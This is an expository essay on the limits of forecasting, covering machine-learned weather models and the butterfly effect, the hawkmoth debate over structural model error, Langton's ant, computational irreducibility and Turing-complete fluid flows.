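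Vonich and Hakim looked for the starting state that would have given the best forecast, rather than asking how fast errors grow. They ran GraphCast from the ERA5 state, compared the forecast with the actual weather, and calculated how each number in the starting state contributed to the error. Then they adjusted the numbers slightly and ran the forecast again. They began by fitting the first two days, then lengthened the period three days at a time.

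They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. Ten days into the forecast, the mean squared error was 86 per cent lower than in forecasts from the unadjusted starts, so the typical error was about 63 per cent lower. The mean squared error fell by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted a longer period, up to 32 days. Forecasters often judge skill by the correlation between forecast and actual departures from normal, and treat 0.6 as the lowest useful value. For the large-scale pressure pattern, the 61 forecasts stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and did better than chance for 33.

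Vonich and Hakim chose each starting state using the weather of the following weeks, so none of these was a forecast in the ordinary sense. Because small differences grow in a chaotic system, later states reveal the starting state far more precisely than any measurement available to a forecaster working in real time. In the map x → 4x(1 − x), for example, someone who records only whether x is above or below one half at each of 20 steps can work out the starting value to within about a millionth.

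Adjusting the starting state with hindsight can also compensate for faults in GraphCast itself. The two input states contain roughly ten million numbers, all of which can be adjusted. If GraphCast tends to weaken a certain kind of storm, starting with a storm that is too strong will improve the forecast while making the starting state less accurate. To see how much of the gain came from such compensation, Vonich and Hakim ran the adjusted states through Huawei's Pangu-Weather, a learned model with a different design. Pangu-Weather's improvement peaked at 21 per cent on the fourth day, when GraphCast's was 62 per cent, and some of its forecasts got worse.

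The comparison is somewhat unfair to the adjusted states. Pangu-Weather takes only one of the two input times, does not use vertical winds, and works on a finer grid, so some of the information was lost in the transfer. Part of the correction also seems to be real. On average the adjustments strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other evidence suggests that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But adding the average adjustment to every start reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent. Nearly all the gain came from corrections specific to each date, which nobody yet knows how to find without knowing the later weather.

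Vonich and Hakim conclude more broadly that the atmosphere is probably predictable at large scales for at least this long, and that small-scale errors may have little effect on large scales. This is possible, but it doesn't follow from their results, which show that from some starting state GraphCast stays close to the real weather for about a month. The version they used has grid points about 110 kilometres apart and six-hour time steps, so it leaves out the small, fast motions in Lorenz's argument.

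### Learned models without the butterfly effect

Tobias Selz and George Craig tested in 2023 whether a learned model shows the butterfly effect in the strict sense. As Palmer describes it, they ran pairs of forecasts with Pangu-Weather and with a physics-based model called ICON. When the two starting states in each pair differed by about as much as today's measurement errors, the two models behaved similarly. When the difference was 1,000 times smaller, it grew very fast in ICON, as Lorenz's argument implies, but not in Pangu-Weather.

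Pangu-Weather is still chaotic. Vonich and Hakim give its error-doubling time as about one day, so making the initial error a thousand times smaller would keep two runs of the model close for about ten more days, and a further thousandfold reduction would add another ten. In 2026 Selz and Craig found the same gap in learned models of quite different designs. Palmer's explanation is that the effect never appears in the training data, because the errors in a reanalysis's smallest motions are already about as large as they can be.

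Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained neural networks to work backward, predicting yesterday's weather from today's. On ERA5, the ordinary forecasting network stayed useful for 9.1 days and the backward network for 6.5.

It should be practically impossible to run the atmosphere backwards like this. Heat spreading along a metal bar evens out the hot and cold spots. Solving the equation in reverse amplifies every slight unevenness, including the computer's rounding errors, until the numbers grow without bound. Friction and mixing even out the winds in a similar way. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the equations of simpler systems backwards, the solutions did grow without bound.

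They trace both oddities to *coarse-graining*, replacing a detailed description with one that keeps only large or slow variables. ERA5 leaves out small eddies, and a network trained on states 24 hours apart has no examples of what happens in between. They tested this explanation on a system Lorenz devised in 1996, in which 8 large, slow variables are coupled to 256 small ones that change about ten times faster. The complete data are available for this system, so the experimenter can choose how much to leave out.

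Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained twelve networks of identical design, half to run forwards and half backwards. The training data contained either the slow variables alone or all 264 variables, sampled every ten, five or one steps of the program that solves the equations. The networks trained on the coarsest data behaved like learned weather models. They forecast well, they could run backwards, and small errors grew at the same rate however small they were. With the complete data, tiny errors grew explosively and the backward runs blew up, as they do when a computer solves the equations. The forecasts of the slow variables were also about seven times worse.

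Surprisingly, more complete data gave worse forecasts. A network that has only the slow variables learns the average effect of the fast ones on them. It does not forecast the fast variables, so it makes no errors there that could spread. Errors in the slow variables grow about eight times faster in the full system than in the network trained on the coarsest data. The network with complete data reproduces the faster rate, and because it copies the system imperfectly, its own small errors presumably grow at that rate too.

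Hassanzadeh and colleagues then found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step shortened from 24 hours to one, small errors began to grow in a butterfly-like way, and the useful forecast shrank from 9.3 days to 2.0. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with Lorenz's system, because the one-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day and each run adds errors, which might alone explain the worse forecasts. Pangu-Weather's designers meant users to take the longest steps available. The one-hour network also generates more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that its error growth is the real butterfly effect. In Lorenz's system, they could change the variables while keeping the step the same. The networks trained on the slow variables alone kept behaving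 like learned weather models even at the shortest step, so a short step is not enough to produce the effect.

These learned models do not remove Lorenz's limit. The slow growth of small errors describes how quickly two runs of the same network diverge. In the real atmosphere, small eddies still affect large ones in ways that the network can only average over. The best of the ordinary forecasts in these experiments lasted a little over nine days, well short of two weeks.

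The missing growth matters more for an ensemble, because runs that separate too slowly make a forecast look more certain than it is. Some newer models learn to produce ensembles directly. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four of them (GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM-ENS) against the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which solves physical equations. In all four, the differences between runs correctly spread from smaller to larger scales over five days, but Chen and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small differences.

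The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears. At a scale of 400 kilometres, three of the four models and the ECMWF ensemble started with differences already about as large as they could get, so those differences could not grow rapidly. Only NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a physics-based core with learned parts, started with much smaller differences, and they shrank for a few hours when they should have grown rapidly. All the runs began on a single date, 26 June 2021. Selz and Craig's experiments, which deliberately started with tiny differences, are a better test, and GenCast and an earlier version of FourCastNet failed it.

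### Forecasts for weeks three and four

*Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in October 2026, describes probabilistic bias correction, a method that improves forecasts for well beyond two weeks ahead. It takes an existing ensemble forecast, from a physics-based or a learned model, and corrects the model's recurring errors. One part learns from past forecasts how far the probabilities are usually off for a given place and time of year. The other blends the forecast with recent observations and long-run averages. The final forecast is the mean of the two.

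It forecasts the average temperature two metres above land, the total rain and snow over land, and the average air pressure at sea level. Each forecast covers a whole week, either days 19 to 25 or days 26 to 32, and a square of the map 1.5 degrees on each side. It gives the probability that the week's value will fall into each of five ranges that were equally common in the past 20 years. For example, it might give a 30 per cent chance that the week's rainfall in Lisbon will be in the wettest fifth, but it does not predict whether it will rain there on a particular day.

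The skill score is 0 for someone who always gives each range a 20 per cent chance and 1 for a perfect forecast. A forecaster who gave the five ranges chances of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent, and whose probabilities were exactly right, would score about 0.08 on average. Most scores in this field are around that level. Over 2025, the method doubled the average score of ECMWF's learned model for these lead times, from 0.03 to about 0.06. The MIT News article *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out* (Winn, 2026) describes a doubling of "forecasting accuracy", which makes the improvement sound larger than it is.

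The method was still a real improvement. In ECMWF's international competition in autumn 2025, teams had to submit their forecasts before the weather happened, so they could not use hindsight. Guan and colleagues' entry, built with the method, came first for all three quantities in both weeks, ahead of 34 teams and the models of six national and international weather centres. For rain and snow it scored between 0.06 and 0.07, while all six centres' models did worse than the long-run averages.

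Judah Cohen, who helped develop the method, told Winn he had "never really believed" completely in Lorenz's two-week limit, because the atmosphere repeatedly falls into the same patterns. But the results don't contradict Lorenz, whose limit applied to the day-to-day sequence of weather. In *Climatic Predictability* he treated averages over time separately. Sea-surface temperature influences the weather and changes much more slowly. Lorenz reasoned that if a warm patch of ocean makes some kinds of weather more likely, forecasts of average weather should have some skill for as long as the sea temperature is itself predictable, and that over moderate periods one can predict it simply by assuming it will stay the same.

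Leung and colleagues likewise attribute most of the skill beyond two weeks to averaging over time and to slowly changing parts of the climate system. The competition does not show where the new method's skill comes from, but one result fits this explanation. When Guan and colleagues tested the method's two parts separately on ECMWF's physics-based model, the part that uses recent observations and long-run averages accounted for more of the improvement over ECMWF's own corrections.

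## When the known rules are slightly wrong

The formula for the forecast horizon assumes that the forecaster has exactly the right rule, which nobody forecasting a real system has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this assumption the perfect model scenario, in which whatever is true of the model is also true of the system.

An astronomer who has a comet's position slightly wrong has made an error in the starting state. One who uses the right equation but the wrong mass for Jupiter has made a parameter error, which a more accurate mass would correct. *Structural model error* is error in the form of the rule itself, which no choice of numbers can correct. Astronomers made this kind of error when they left out the push of gas escaping from Halley's comet.

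Structural errors can have large effects. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017) gives the example of viscosity, which makes no difference to most of the air around a wing, although aeroplanes could not fly without it. It also notes that, seven to ten days ahead, ECMWF's ensemble correctly forecast that Hurricane Sandy would come ashore near New York, while the ensemble from the American weather centre NCEP forecast that it would head out to sea.

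### The demon's apprentices

*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that structural error limits forecasts more severely than chaos does. In the paper, Laplace's demon has two apprentices who can calculate anything instantly but have the same imprecise measurements of the starting state. The senior apprentice knows the true rule, while the freshman has a slightly wrong one.

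Chaos ruins point forecasts, but the senior apprentice has a remedy. She can spread her probability over all the starting states that fit her measurements and use the true rule to move the whole distribution forward. The resulting probabilities are as informative as her measurements allow. The freshman does the same with his own rule, assuming that a rule close enough to the truth gives forecasts close enough to be useful. Frigg and colleagues argue that this assumption fails, and that an error in the rule has no equally effective remedy. They conclude that even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model (one whose output is not proportional to its input) compromises its probabilities as a guide to decisions.

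Their example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. The state x is the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, and each step is a week. The freshman's rule is the familiar 4x(1 − x). The true rule is

(1 − ε)4x(1 − x) + (16ε/5)x(1 − 2x² + x³), with ε = 0.1.

This rule gives the freshman's answer, u = 4x(1 − x), minus u(1 − u)/50, although it looks very different. The two rules therefore never differ by more than 0.005 in a single week.

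Even if the freshman learns from the demon's notes that the starting density is exactly 0.3, his forecast still goes wrong within ten weeks.

| Week | True density | Freshman's rule from 0.3 | Freshman's rule from 0.299624 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.538 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.346 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.345 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

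(The true density is not settling down. It is passing close to a two-week cycle, which it soon leaves.)

Each week the wrong rule adds a new error, and chaos doubles, on average, the error already there. If the new error is typically m, the total after t weeks is roughly

m(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(t−1)) = m(2^t − 1).

A small error of size m in the rule does about as much damage as a measurement error of size m at the start, which would grow to about m × 2^t after t weeks. Making the rule ten times more accurate therefore extends the forecast by only about three weeks. Better measurements do not help, because the rule adds the error again every week.

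Frigg and colleagues ran the probabilistic version with 1,024 starting values close to the true one. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 equal parts and counted how many values fell in each part under each rule. The two distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but barely overlapped after eight. The freshman gave high probabilities to densities that did not occur and a very low one to the density that did. In 2,048 repetitions from random starts, his eight-week probabilities were close to the senior's only about a quarter of the time, and almost half the time they were about as bad as in the first run.

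By weeks 16 and 32 the two distributions looked alike again, because both had spread out towards the pond's long-run pattern. So the freshman's probabilities are seriously misleading only for a time, and only because his measurements are so precise. The two distributions could still be separate after eight doublings only because the starting values were packed into a tiny part of the range. With a starting spread of 0.05, both would have covered most of the range by week eight, and the freshman's probabilities would have been vague rather than wrong.

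### The casino

Since the four-week forecasts look good, the freshman opens a casino that takes bets on the density four weeks ahead. He sets the odds from his own probabilities, so an event he gives one chance in four pays £4 for every £1 bet. Nine gamblers, who know nothing that he doesn't, start with £1,000 each and bet a tenth of their money every round. One bets on events to which the freshman gives a probability above 1/2, the next on those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down to those below 1/256.

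After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their original money and the other two were broke. Frigg and colleagues then opened 2,048 casinos with £1 million each and different starting distributions. Most went bust after a few rounds, and none lasted past round 40.

These losses come mainly from events that the freshman wrongly thinks are very unlikely. If he gives an event probability p and it happens with frequency q, each £1 bet on it returns q/p on average. He gains at most the stake when p is too high, but he can lose many times the stake when p is far too low. For example, if he rates an event at 1 in 200 and it happens 1 time in 20, he pays back an average of £10 for every £1 bet.

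The freshman can protect himself by shortening the odds. If he treats no event as less likely than 0.05, only two gamblers still win, and with a floor of 0.2 none do. But his numbers are then no longer probabilities, because they can add up to more than 1. With a floor of 0.2, an event he thinks 95 per cent likely counts as 0.95 and its failure to happen counts as 0.2, which makes 1.15. Frigg and colleagues accept this, and argue that someone with an imperfect model should not hold beliefs in the form of ordinary probabilities.

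In *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, Bschir and Braunack-Mayer object that statistics already has many tools for handling doubt about a model, though they concede that climate models are a hard case. One tool is to take a weighted average of many models' forecasts. Frigg and colleagues had already replied that nobody can define the set of all possible models or find a non-arbitrary way to weight them, and that the models people try may not include a correct one. Because of these problems, averaging cannot guarantee the right probabilities, but it might still improve on a single model's.

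### Does the pond generalise?

The pond example shows only that a small error in a rule can ruin a forecast. Frigg and colleagues appeal to *structural stability* to argue that such errors normally do. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change in its equation changes its trajectories only a little. Under Andronov and Pontrjagin's 1937 definition, for any tolerance, however small, all sufficiently small changes to the rule must produce trajectories that match the original ones once each point is moved by less than that tolerance.

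Most continuous flows in two dimensions pass this test, but such flows cannot be chaotic. In 1966 Stephen Smale showed that in general some systems have no stable system anywhere near them. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who makes predictions with a nonlinear model should first have to show that it is stable. They call the way a small structural error can destroy a model's forecasts the *hawkmoth effect*, a name Erica Thompson coined in 2013 by analogy with the butterfly effect. (Hawkmoths, they explain, are better camouflaged.)

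Nabergall and colleagues reply that a lack of structural stability has no such consequences. A system fails the test even if only one slightly altered version of its rules produces trajectories that don't match, and even if the mismatch is tiny. Failing therefore doesn't show what most small errors do, how large their effects become or how soon. They point out that the solar system is structurally unstable, but astronomers predict it very well. Smale's theorem also doesn't show that unstable systems are common. For example, fractions lie arbitrarily close to every number, yet a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fraction. The theorems also apply only to rules that can be uniquely reversed, and the freshman's rule can't be, since 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

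The pond gives another reason to doubt that structural stability is the right test. In the last column of the table, the freshman's rule starts from 0.299624 instead of 0.3 and stays within about 0.002 of the true density in all ten weeks. Every true trajectory has a start like this, from which the freshman's rule stays within about 0.005 of it forever. We can find that start by working backwards from a later week. Each step back halves errors on average instead of doubling them, so the weekly errors add up to no more than m(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = m. The two rules' trajectories therefore match as structural stability requires, but the freshman's forecasts still fail because he starts from the true state and the matching trajectory starts from a slightly different one.

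A model's trajectory *shadows* the real one if it stays close to it throughout. Frigg and colleagues cite an argument by Judd and Smith (2004) that, under very general assumptions, an imperfect model has no trajectory that matches the observations to within measurement error. The pond is a mild case, because with measurement errors much larger than 0.005, it would take a long time to rule out the freshman's shadowing trajectory. But that trajectory would not help him forecast, because he would need to know the later densities to find its starting point.

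The critics also dispute that the two rules are close. Frigg and colleagues measure closeness by the largest difference after one step. Nabergall and colleagues prove that one can add any bounded function to a rule and still pass this test if one scales the function down enough. The rules that count as close to the freshman's therefore include some that behave very differently from it and some that don't. Nobody has shown that errors in climate models resemble the one in the pond. Nabergall and colleagues add that the error in the pond looks small only because large terms nearly cancel between 0 and 1, and that it grows quickly outside that range.

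This last point is weak, because the density never leaves the range. The slopes of the two curves are also close, differing by at most 0.08, while the slope itself can be as large as 4. The more general objection has some force, but an error does not have to be specially designed to grow. In a chaotic system almost any error will, whether it is in the rule or in the measurements. The example is special because the freshman's measurements are so much more accurate than his rule.

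Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, describe the step from the pond to climate models as an argument by analogy, which differences between the two can weaken. Nabergall and colleagues report that modellers usually find that small changes in a model's structure make little difference to the climate it simulates or to its forecasts. They still say that structural error is the main source of growing error in weather forecasts, but they think that only evidence about a particular model can show how much harm it does in that model.

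Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that these criticisms fail. Their restated claim is that if a model's dynamics is structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how well the model can produce probabilities fit for decisions. This is narrower than the 2014 claim, which covered any nonlinear model with the slightest error. It also doesn't specify how large the effect is in any given model, and the critics' case-by-case approach to that question seems right.

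### Which part of a weather forecast was wrong?

Even with evidence about a particular model, it can be hard to tell an error in the rule from an error in the starting state. Someone who judged the freshman's rule by the last column of the table would conclude that the rule was excellent and that the pond had started at 0.299624. Both conclusions would be wrong, because the error in the starting value offsets the error in the rule.

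In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim looked for this kind of compensation in GraphCast. In their earlier work, which produced the 30-day result, they had adjusted only the starting state to fit the weather that followed. This time they also tried keeping the starting state fixed and adjusting the network. They used low-rank adaptation, which changes a network's learned numbers, or weights, through a much smaller set of adjustable numbers, in this case about 180,000 for 36.7 million weights. They fitted a separate correction for each of 36 ten-day periods in 2017.

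The two approaches worked about equally well. Over ten days, correcting the starting state reduced GraphCast's error by 79 per cent, correcting the model by 76 per cent, and correcting both by 80 per cent. When Vonich and Hakim gradually shifted the balance from one kind of correction to the other, the quality of the forecasts barely changed. They therefore could not tell from the quality of the fit whether the starting state or the model had been wrong.

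To separate errors in the starting state from faults in GraphCast, they used Pangu-Weather again, this time as a check, since changes that only make up for GraphCast's faults should not help a different model. At each step of the fitting, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. If it helped only GraphCast, they rejected it and changed GraphCast's weights instead.

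| Reduction in typical ten-day error from the corrected starting state | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Without the referee | 79% | 14% |
| With the referee | 31% | 21% |

The error is measured in the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level, a standard measure of the large-scale weather pattern. The gap between the two models' improvements fell from 64 percentage points, before rounding, to 10. GraphCast also kept most of its overall improvement, as the new starting states and the changes to its weights together still reduced its error by 75 per cent.

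This suggests that much of the original correction to the starting state was compensating for faults in GraphCast, but it does not prove that the new starting states are more accurate. The gap narrowed mostly because GraphCast's improvement shrank, while Pangu-Weather's rose by only seven points. That rise is not an independent test, since the referee chose the changes by how well they fitted the same later weather. On half of the dates, starting states fitted without a referee produced better Pangu-Weather forecasts than the refereed ones, provided the fitting stopped early enough. The referee could also miss faults that the two models share, as well as biases in ERA5, the data against which the study judged both models.

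The changes to GraphCast's weights don't show any more clearly what was wrong with it. Without the matching starting states, they made the forecast 7 per cent better on the first day but 9 per cent worse by the fifth. When Vonich and Hakim fitted a separate change to the weights for each day of the forecast, the error fell by 87 per cent. They suspect that some of this drop came from *overfitting*, which means matching the noise in past data at the cost of accuracy on new data. They can't separate the real correction from the overfitting, and they are now less sure that their 30-day result shows how far ahead the atmosphere can be forecast.

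## When the only way to learn the outcome is to run the rules

If a forecaster knows the exact rule and the exact starting state, and nothing outside disturbs the system, only the calculation is left. For some systems, the calculation seems to take as many steps as the system itself takes, and for some questions, no method of calculation gives an answer in every case.

### An ant on a grid

Langton's ant, which Christopher Langton introduced in 1986, moves on an endless grid of black and white squares. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then changes the square's colour and steps forward. These are the only rules, and they involve no chance.

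*How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (Etse, 2026) describes what happens on a grid that starts all white. The ant makes symmetrical patterns for about 500 steps, then wanders erratically until about step 10,000. After that it repeats a 104-step cycle forever, moving two squares across and two squares up or down each time. People found this "highway" by running the rules, and it is hard to see anything in the rules that suggests the number 104.

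The highway has appeared in every simulation that started with finitely many black squares, but nobody has proved that it always will. *The LLLR generalised Langton's ant* (2025) describes a closely related ant on four colours, which turns left on three of them and right on the fourth. This ant can end up on either of two different highways, which gives some reason for caution about the original.

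We can prove without simulation that Langton's ant eventually leaves every finite region. Etse credits the underlying theorem to Troubetzkoy. The ant makes a quarter turn at every step, so it alternates between horizontal and vertical moves, and it enters any given square either always horizontally or always vertically. If it stayed in a finite region for ever, it would keep returning to some squares, and one of these would be the topmost of those furthest to the right. If the ant enters this square horizontally, it must come from the left, and since the square changes colour at each visit, it leaves upwards every second time. This is impossible, because the square above is not one it keeps returning to. If it enters vertically, it leaves to the right every second time, which is impossible for the same reason.

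Etse also proved upper limits on how long the escape can take. The ant can stay in a region of d squares for at most 2^d steps, and in a strip two squares high and n long for at most 6(n − 1). For a strip two squares high and 100 long, the first limit is about 10⁶⁰ steps and the second is 594.

### Computational irreducibility

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram (1985) called a process *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find its outcome is to simulate it or watch it. His examples are *cellular automata*, which are rows or grids of cells that all change at once, each according to its own value and those of its neighbours. In the simplest kind, the cells form a row, each is 0 or 1, and only the two nearest neighbours matter. This kind has 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

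Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Starting from a single 1, this rule produces Pascal's triangle with a 1 in place of every odd number and a 0 in place of every even one. A test on binary digits shows whether any entry is odd, so anyone can calculate the value of a cell in the millionth row without working out the rows before it.

Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated. A cell takes its left neighbour's value if the cell and its right neighbour are both 0, and the opposite value otherwise. Starting from a single 1, the column containing that 1 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. Nobody has found a pattern in the column, or a fundamentally quicker way to reach its millionth value than working through the rows.

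Chaos is a different obstacle, because a chaotic system can still have a shortcut. The map x → 4x(1 − x) is chaotic, but if x is written as sin²θ, each step doubles θ. A forecaster can therefore multiply the starting angle by 2ⁿ to find the state after n steps without computing the ones between. Forecasting further ahead requires knowing the starting angle to more digits, but it still doesn't require running the map.

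*Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that a program that replaces the system's exact steps with nearly identical ones should not count as a shortcut. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives a formal definition of irreducibility that accounts for this, and proves that if a system meets it, no computation of the nth state can be faster than the simulation.

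Wolfram's reason for expecting irreducibility is that some very simple systems are *universal*, meaning that with the right starting state they can carry out any computer program. A shortcut for such a system would be a shortcut for every program. Suppose a forecasting program could always tell, in half the time, whether a given program will print "yes" or "no". Someone could then write a program that applies the forecaster to its own text and prints the opposite of the forecast. The forecast would be wrong, so no such forecaster exists. (Computer scientists have made this precise, and the exact saving that the proof rules out depends on the type of machine.)

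The same argument without a time limit gives *undecidability*. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If one could, someone could write a second program that applies the first to its own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

Irreducibility means that finding an answer takes a lot of computation, whereas an undecidable question has no general method for answering it. To find the colour of a square after a million steps of Langton's ant, anyone can run a million steps. It is harder to find out whether the ant will *ever* visit a certain square, because if it never does, the simulation will run forever without showing that. Etse reports that Gajardo, Moreira and Goles proved the ant universal by building logic circuits into the starting pattern, so some questions about its path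 are undecidable. If the highway conjecture is true, those patterns must have infinitely many squares of each colour. From any other pattern, a forecaster could then run the ant until it reached the open highway and work out every square it would visit.

### A particle that computes

Physicists mostly study particles and fluids rather than grids. Moore (1990) showed in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* that the path of a single particle can be undecidable too.

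Moore started from the *Turing machine*, a model of a computer that has an endless tape of symbols and a head with a finite number of internal states. At each step the head reads the symbol in front of it. That symbol and the head's current state determine what the head writes, which state it goes into and whether it moves left or right.

An endless string of 0s and 1s can represent the whole machine, with a binary point marking the position of the head. The digits to the right of the binary point, read as a binary fraction, give a number x, and those to the left, read outwards, give a number y. For example, …0001.1010… gives x = 0.625 and y = 0.5. Moving the binary point one place to the right gives …0011.0100…, or x = 0.25 and y = 0.75. This doubles x and drops the whole number, then adds the dropped number to y and halves the result. So a single location (x, y) in a square can hold the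 entire tape, and a step of the machine stretches part of the square in one direction and squeezes it in the other.

Curved mirrors can do the stretching and squeezing. In Moore's design, a particle rises through a flat surface at the point (x, y), bounces off a set of mirrors and returns to the surface from below at the point representing the tape's next state. A finite number of mirrors is enough, because each step depends on only the first few digits of x and y. Quanta Magazine (2025) compares the apparatus to a pinball machine whose bumpers one could arrange to calculate digits of pi or choose a chess move.

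The Turing machine stops if and only if the particle enters a certain region. So no method can tell, for every starting point, whether the particle will ever get there, even given its exact starting position. Moore found that nearly every other question about the particle's long-term behaviour is also undecidable, including whether its motion is chaotic.

The fate of a particular particle may still be knowable. Moore's example was a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops if it finds one. In 1990 nobody knew whether the corresponding particle would reach the region. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem a few years later showed that it never will, which no simulation could have done.

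### Computing with fluids

Moore also asked whether a moving fluid could compute. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (2020), Cardona, Miranda and colleagues found a flow that can. It obeys the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and it is steady, meaning that the velocity at each point never changes. For every input to a universal Turing machine, one can compute a starting point and a region such that a particle carried by the flow from that point enters the region if and only if the machine stops.

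The flow fills a three-dimensional sphere, which is the surface of a ball in four-dimensional space, with distances measured in a specially chosen way. Later work brought the result somewhat closer to real fluids. Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2021), in *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore*, extended the result to flows that change over time, again in a specially constructed space. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025) covers fluids of any viscosity, using steady flows that viscosity leaves unchanged. It leaves open whether a viscous flow that changes over time can also be Turing complete.

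In October 2026 OpenAI released a manuscript in which an AI model offers a proof of a version of this for fluids. The release includes computer-checkable versions of some supporting lemmas but not of the main theorem, so the result is not yet certain. In the construction, as described in *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a smooth force stirs a fluid that starts at rest in a box with ordinary geometry whose opposite faces are joined. For any Turing machine and input, a procedure gives a force that carries a marked particle into a fixed region if and only if the machine stops. The force need not change after the first unit of time.

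The result is less surprising than it sounds because an outside force stirs the fluid. Xie notes that almost any smooth flow solves the equations if one can choose the force to fit it. The hard part was keeping the force well behaved, for instance by making it constant after the start. Even if the proof is correct, it does not show what a viscous fluid can compute without stirring.

Interest in fluid computers came partly from the mathematician Terence Tao, who suggested using them to show that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 OpenAI agents found such a blow-up in September 2026. That answers Tao's question, but it is a separate question whether the path of a particle in an unstirred viscous flow can be undecidable.

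### How much these results rule out

All of these machines need infinite precision. In Moore's device, each cell of the tape corresponds to half the distance of the one before, so if the surface is a metre wide, the 33rd cell corresponds to about the width of an atom. A real particle could therefore store only a few dozen digits, but undecidability requires an unlimited tape. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* acknowledges that small disturbances can destroy the computation, and Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2024), in *Towards a Fluid computer*, add that some of the known solutions have infinite energy. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) argues that such flows do not emulate Turing machines in the strict sense.

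The fate of a finite system is always decidable, because the system must eventually repeat a state. But running it until it repeats may take too long, since a ring of just 300 cells has 2³⁰⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Whether a shortcut exists for all such systems depends on P versus PSPACE, the unsolved question of whether every problem that can be solved with a modest amount of memory can also be solved in a modest amount of time. If every such problem can, there is a fast way to find the state of the ring after 2³⁰⁰ steps, even under a universal rule. Wolfram, like most computer scientists, assumed that some of them can't. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists 40 groups of AI results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October 2026, and none of them resolves P versus PSPACE.

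The proofs also show only that every forecasting method fails for some starting states of a universal system. Other starting states may be easy to forecast. Wolfram argued more broadly that irreducibility is common in nature. He conceded that the known ways of building computers out of physical systems are "arcane", and that hard problems would be rare if they occurred only there. His evidence was that scientists study many systems only by simulating them. As *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) recognises, this shows that nobody knows a shortcut, but one may still exist.

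Rule 30 is the obvious test case, and whether there is a shortcut to its outcome is still an open question. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered prizes for answers to three questions about its centre column, including whether it ever starts to repeat and how much work it takes to compute the nth value. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that the column never settles to all 0s or all 1s, but could not exclude a repeating pattern two or more values long. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows, using the first 131,072 values, that a machine that produced the nth value by reading the binary digits of n, starting from the last, would need at least 8,191 internal states. This rules out very simple machines of that kind, but a larger machine or a different kind of shortcut remains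 possible.

A forecaster may not need to predict every cell. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarse versions of all 256 elementary rules. They grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single symbol, and checked whether a rule using only the symbols would always agree with the original.

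Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and recorded a block as 1 only when all three cells were 1. Three steps of rule 146 on the cells then match one step of rule 128 on the blocks, where a block becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. This works because three 1s in a row can arise under rule 146 only from five in a row. Every unbroken run of 1s therefore loses one cell at each end per step, and a run of 101 cells shrinks to three after 49 steps, whatever the surrounding cells are.

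They found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules, but these don't always make prediction easier, because the coarse rule is often about as complicated as the original. Rule 105, for example, turns into rule 150. They found no coarse version of the other 16 rules, which include rule 30, and could not tell whether the reason was limited computing power or something deeper.

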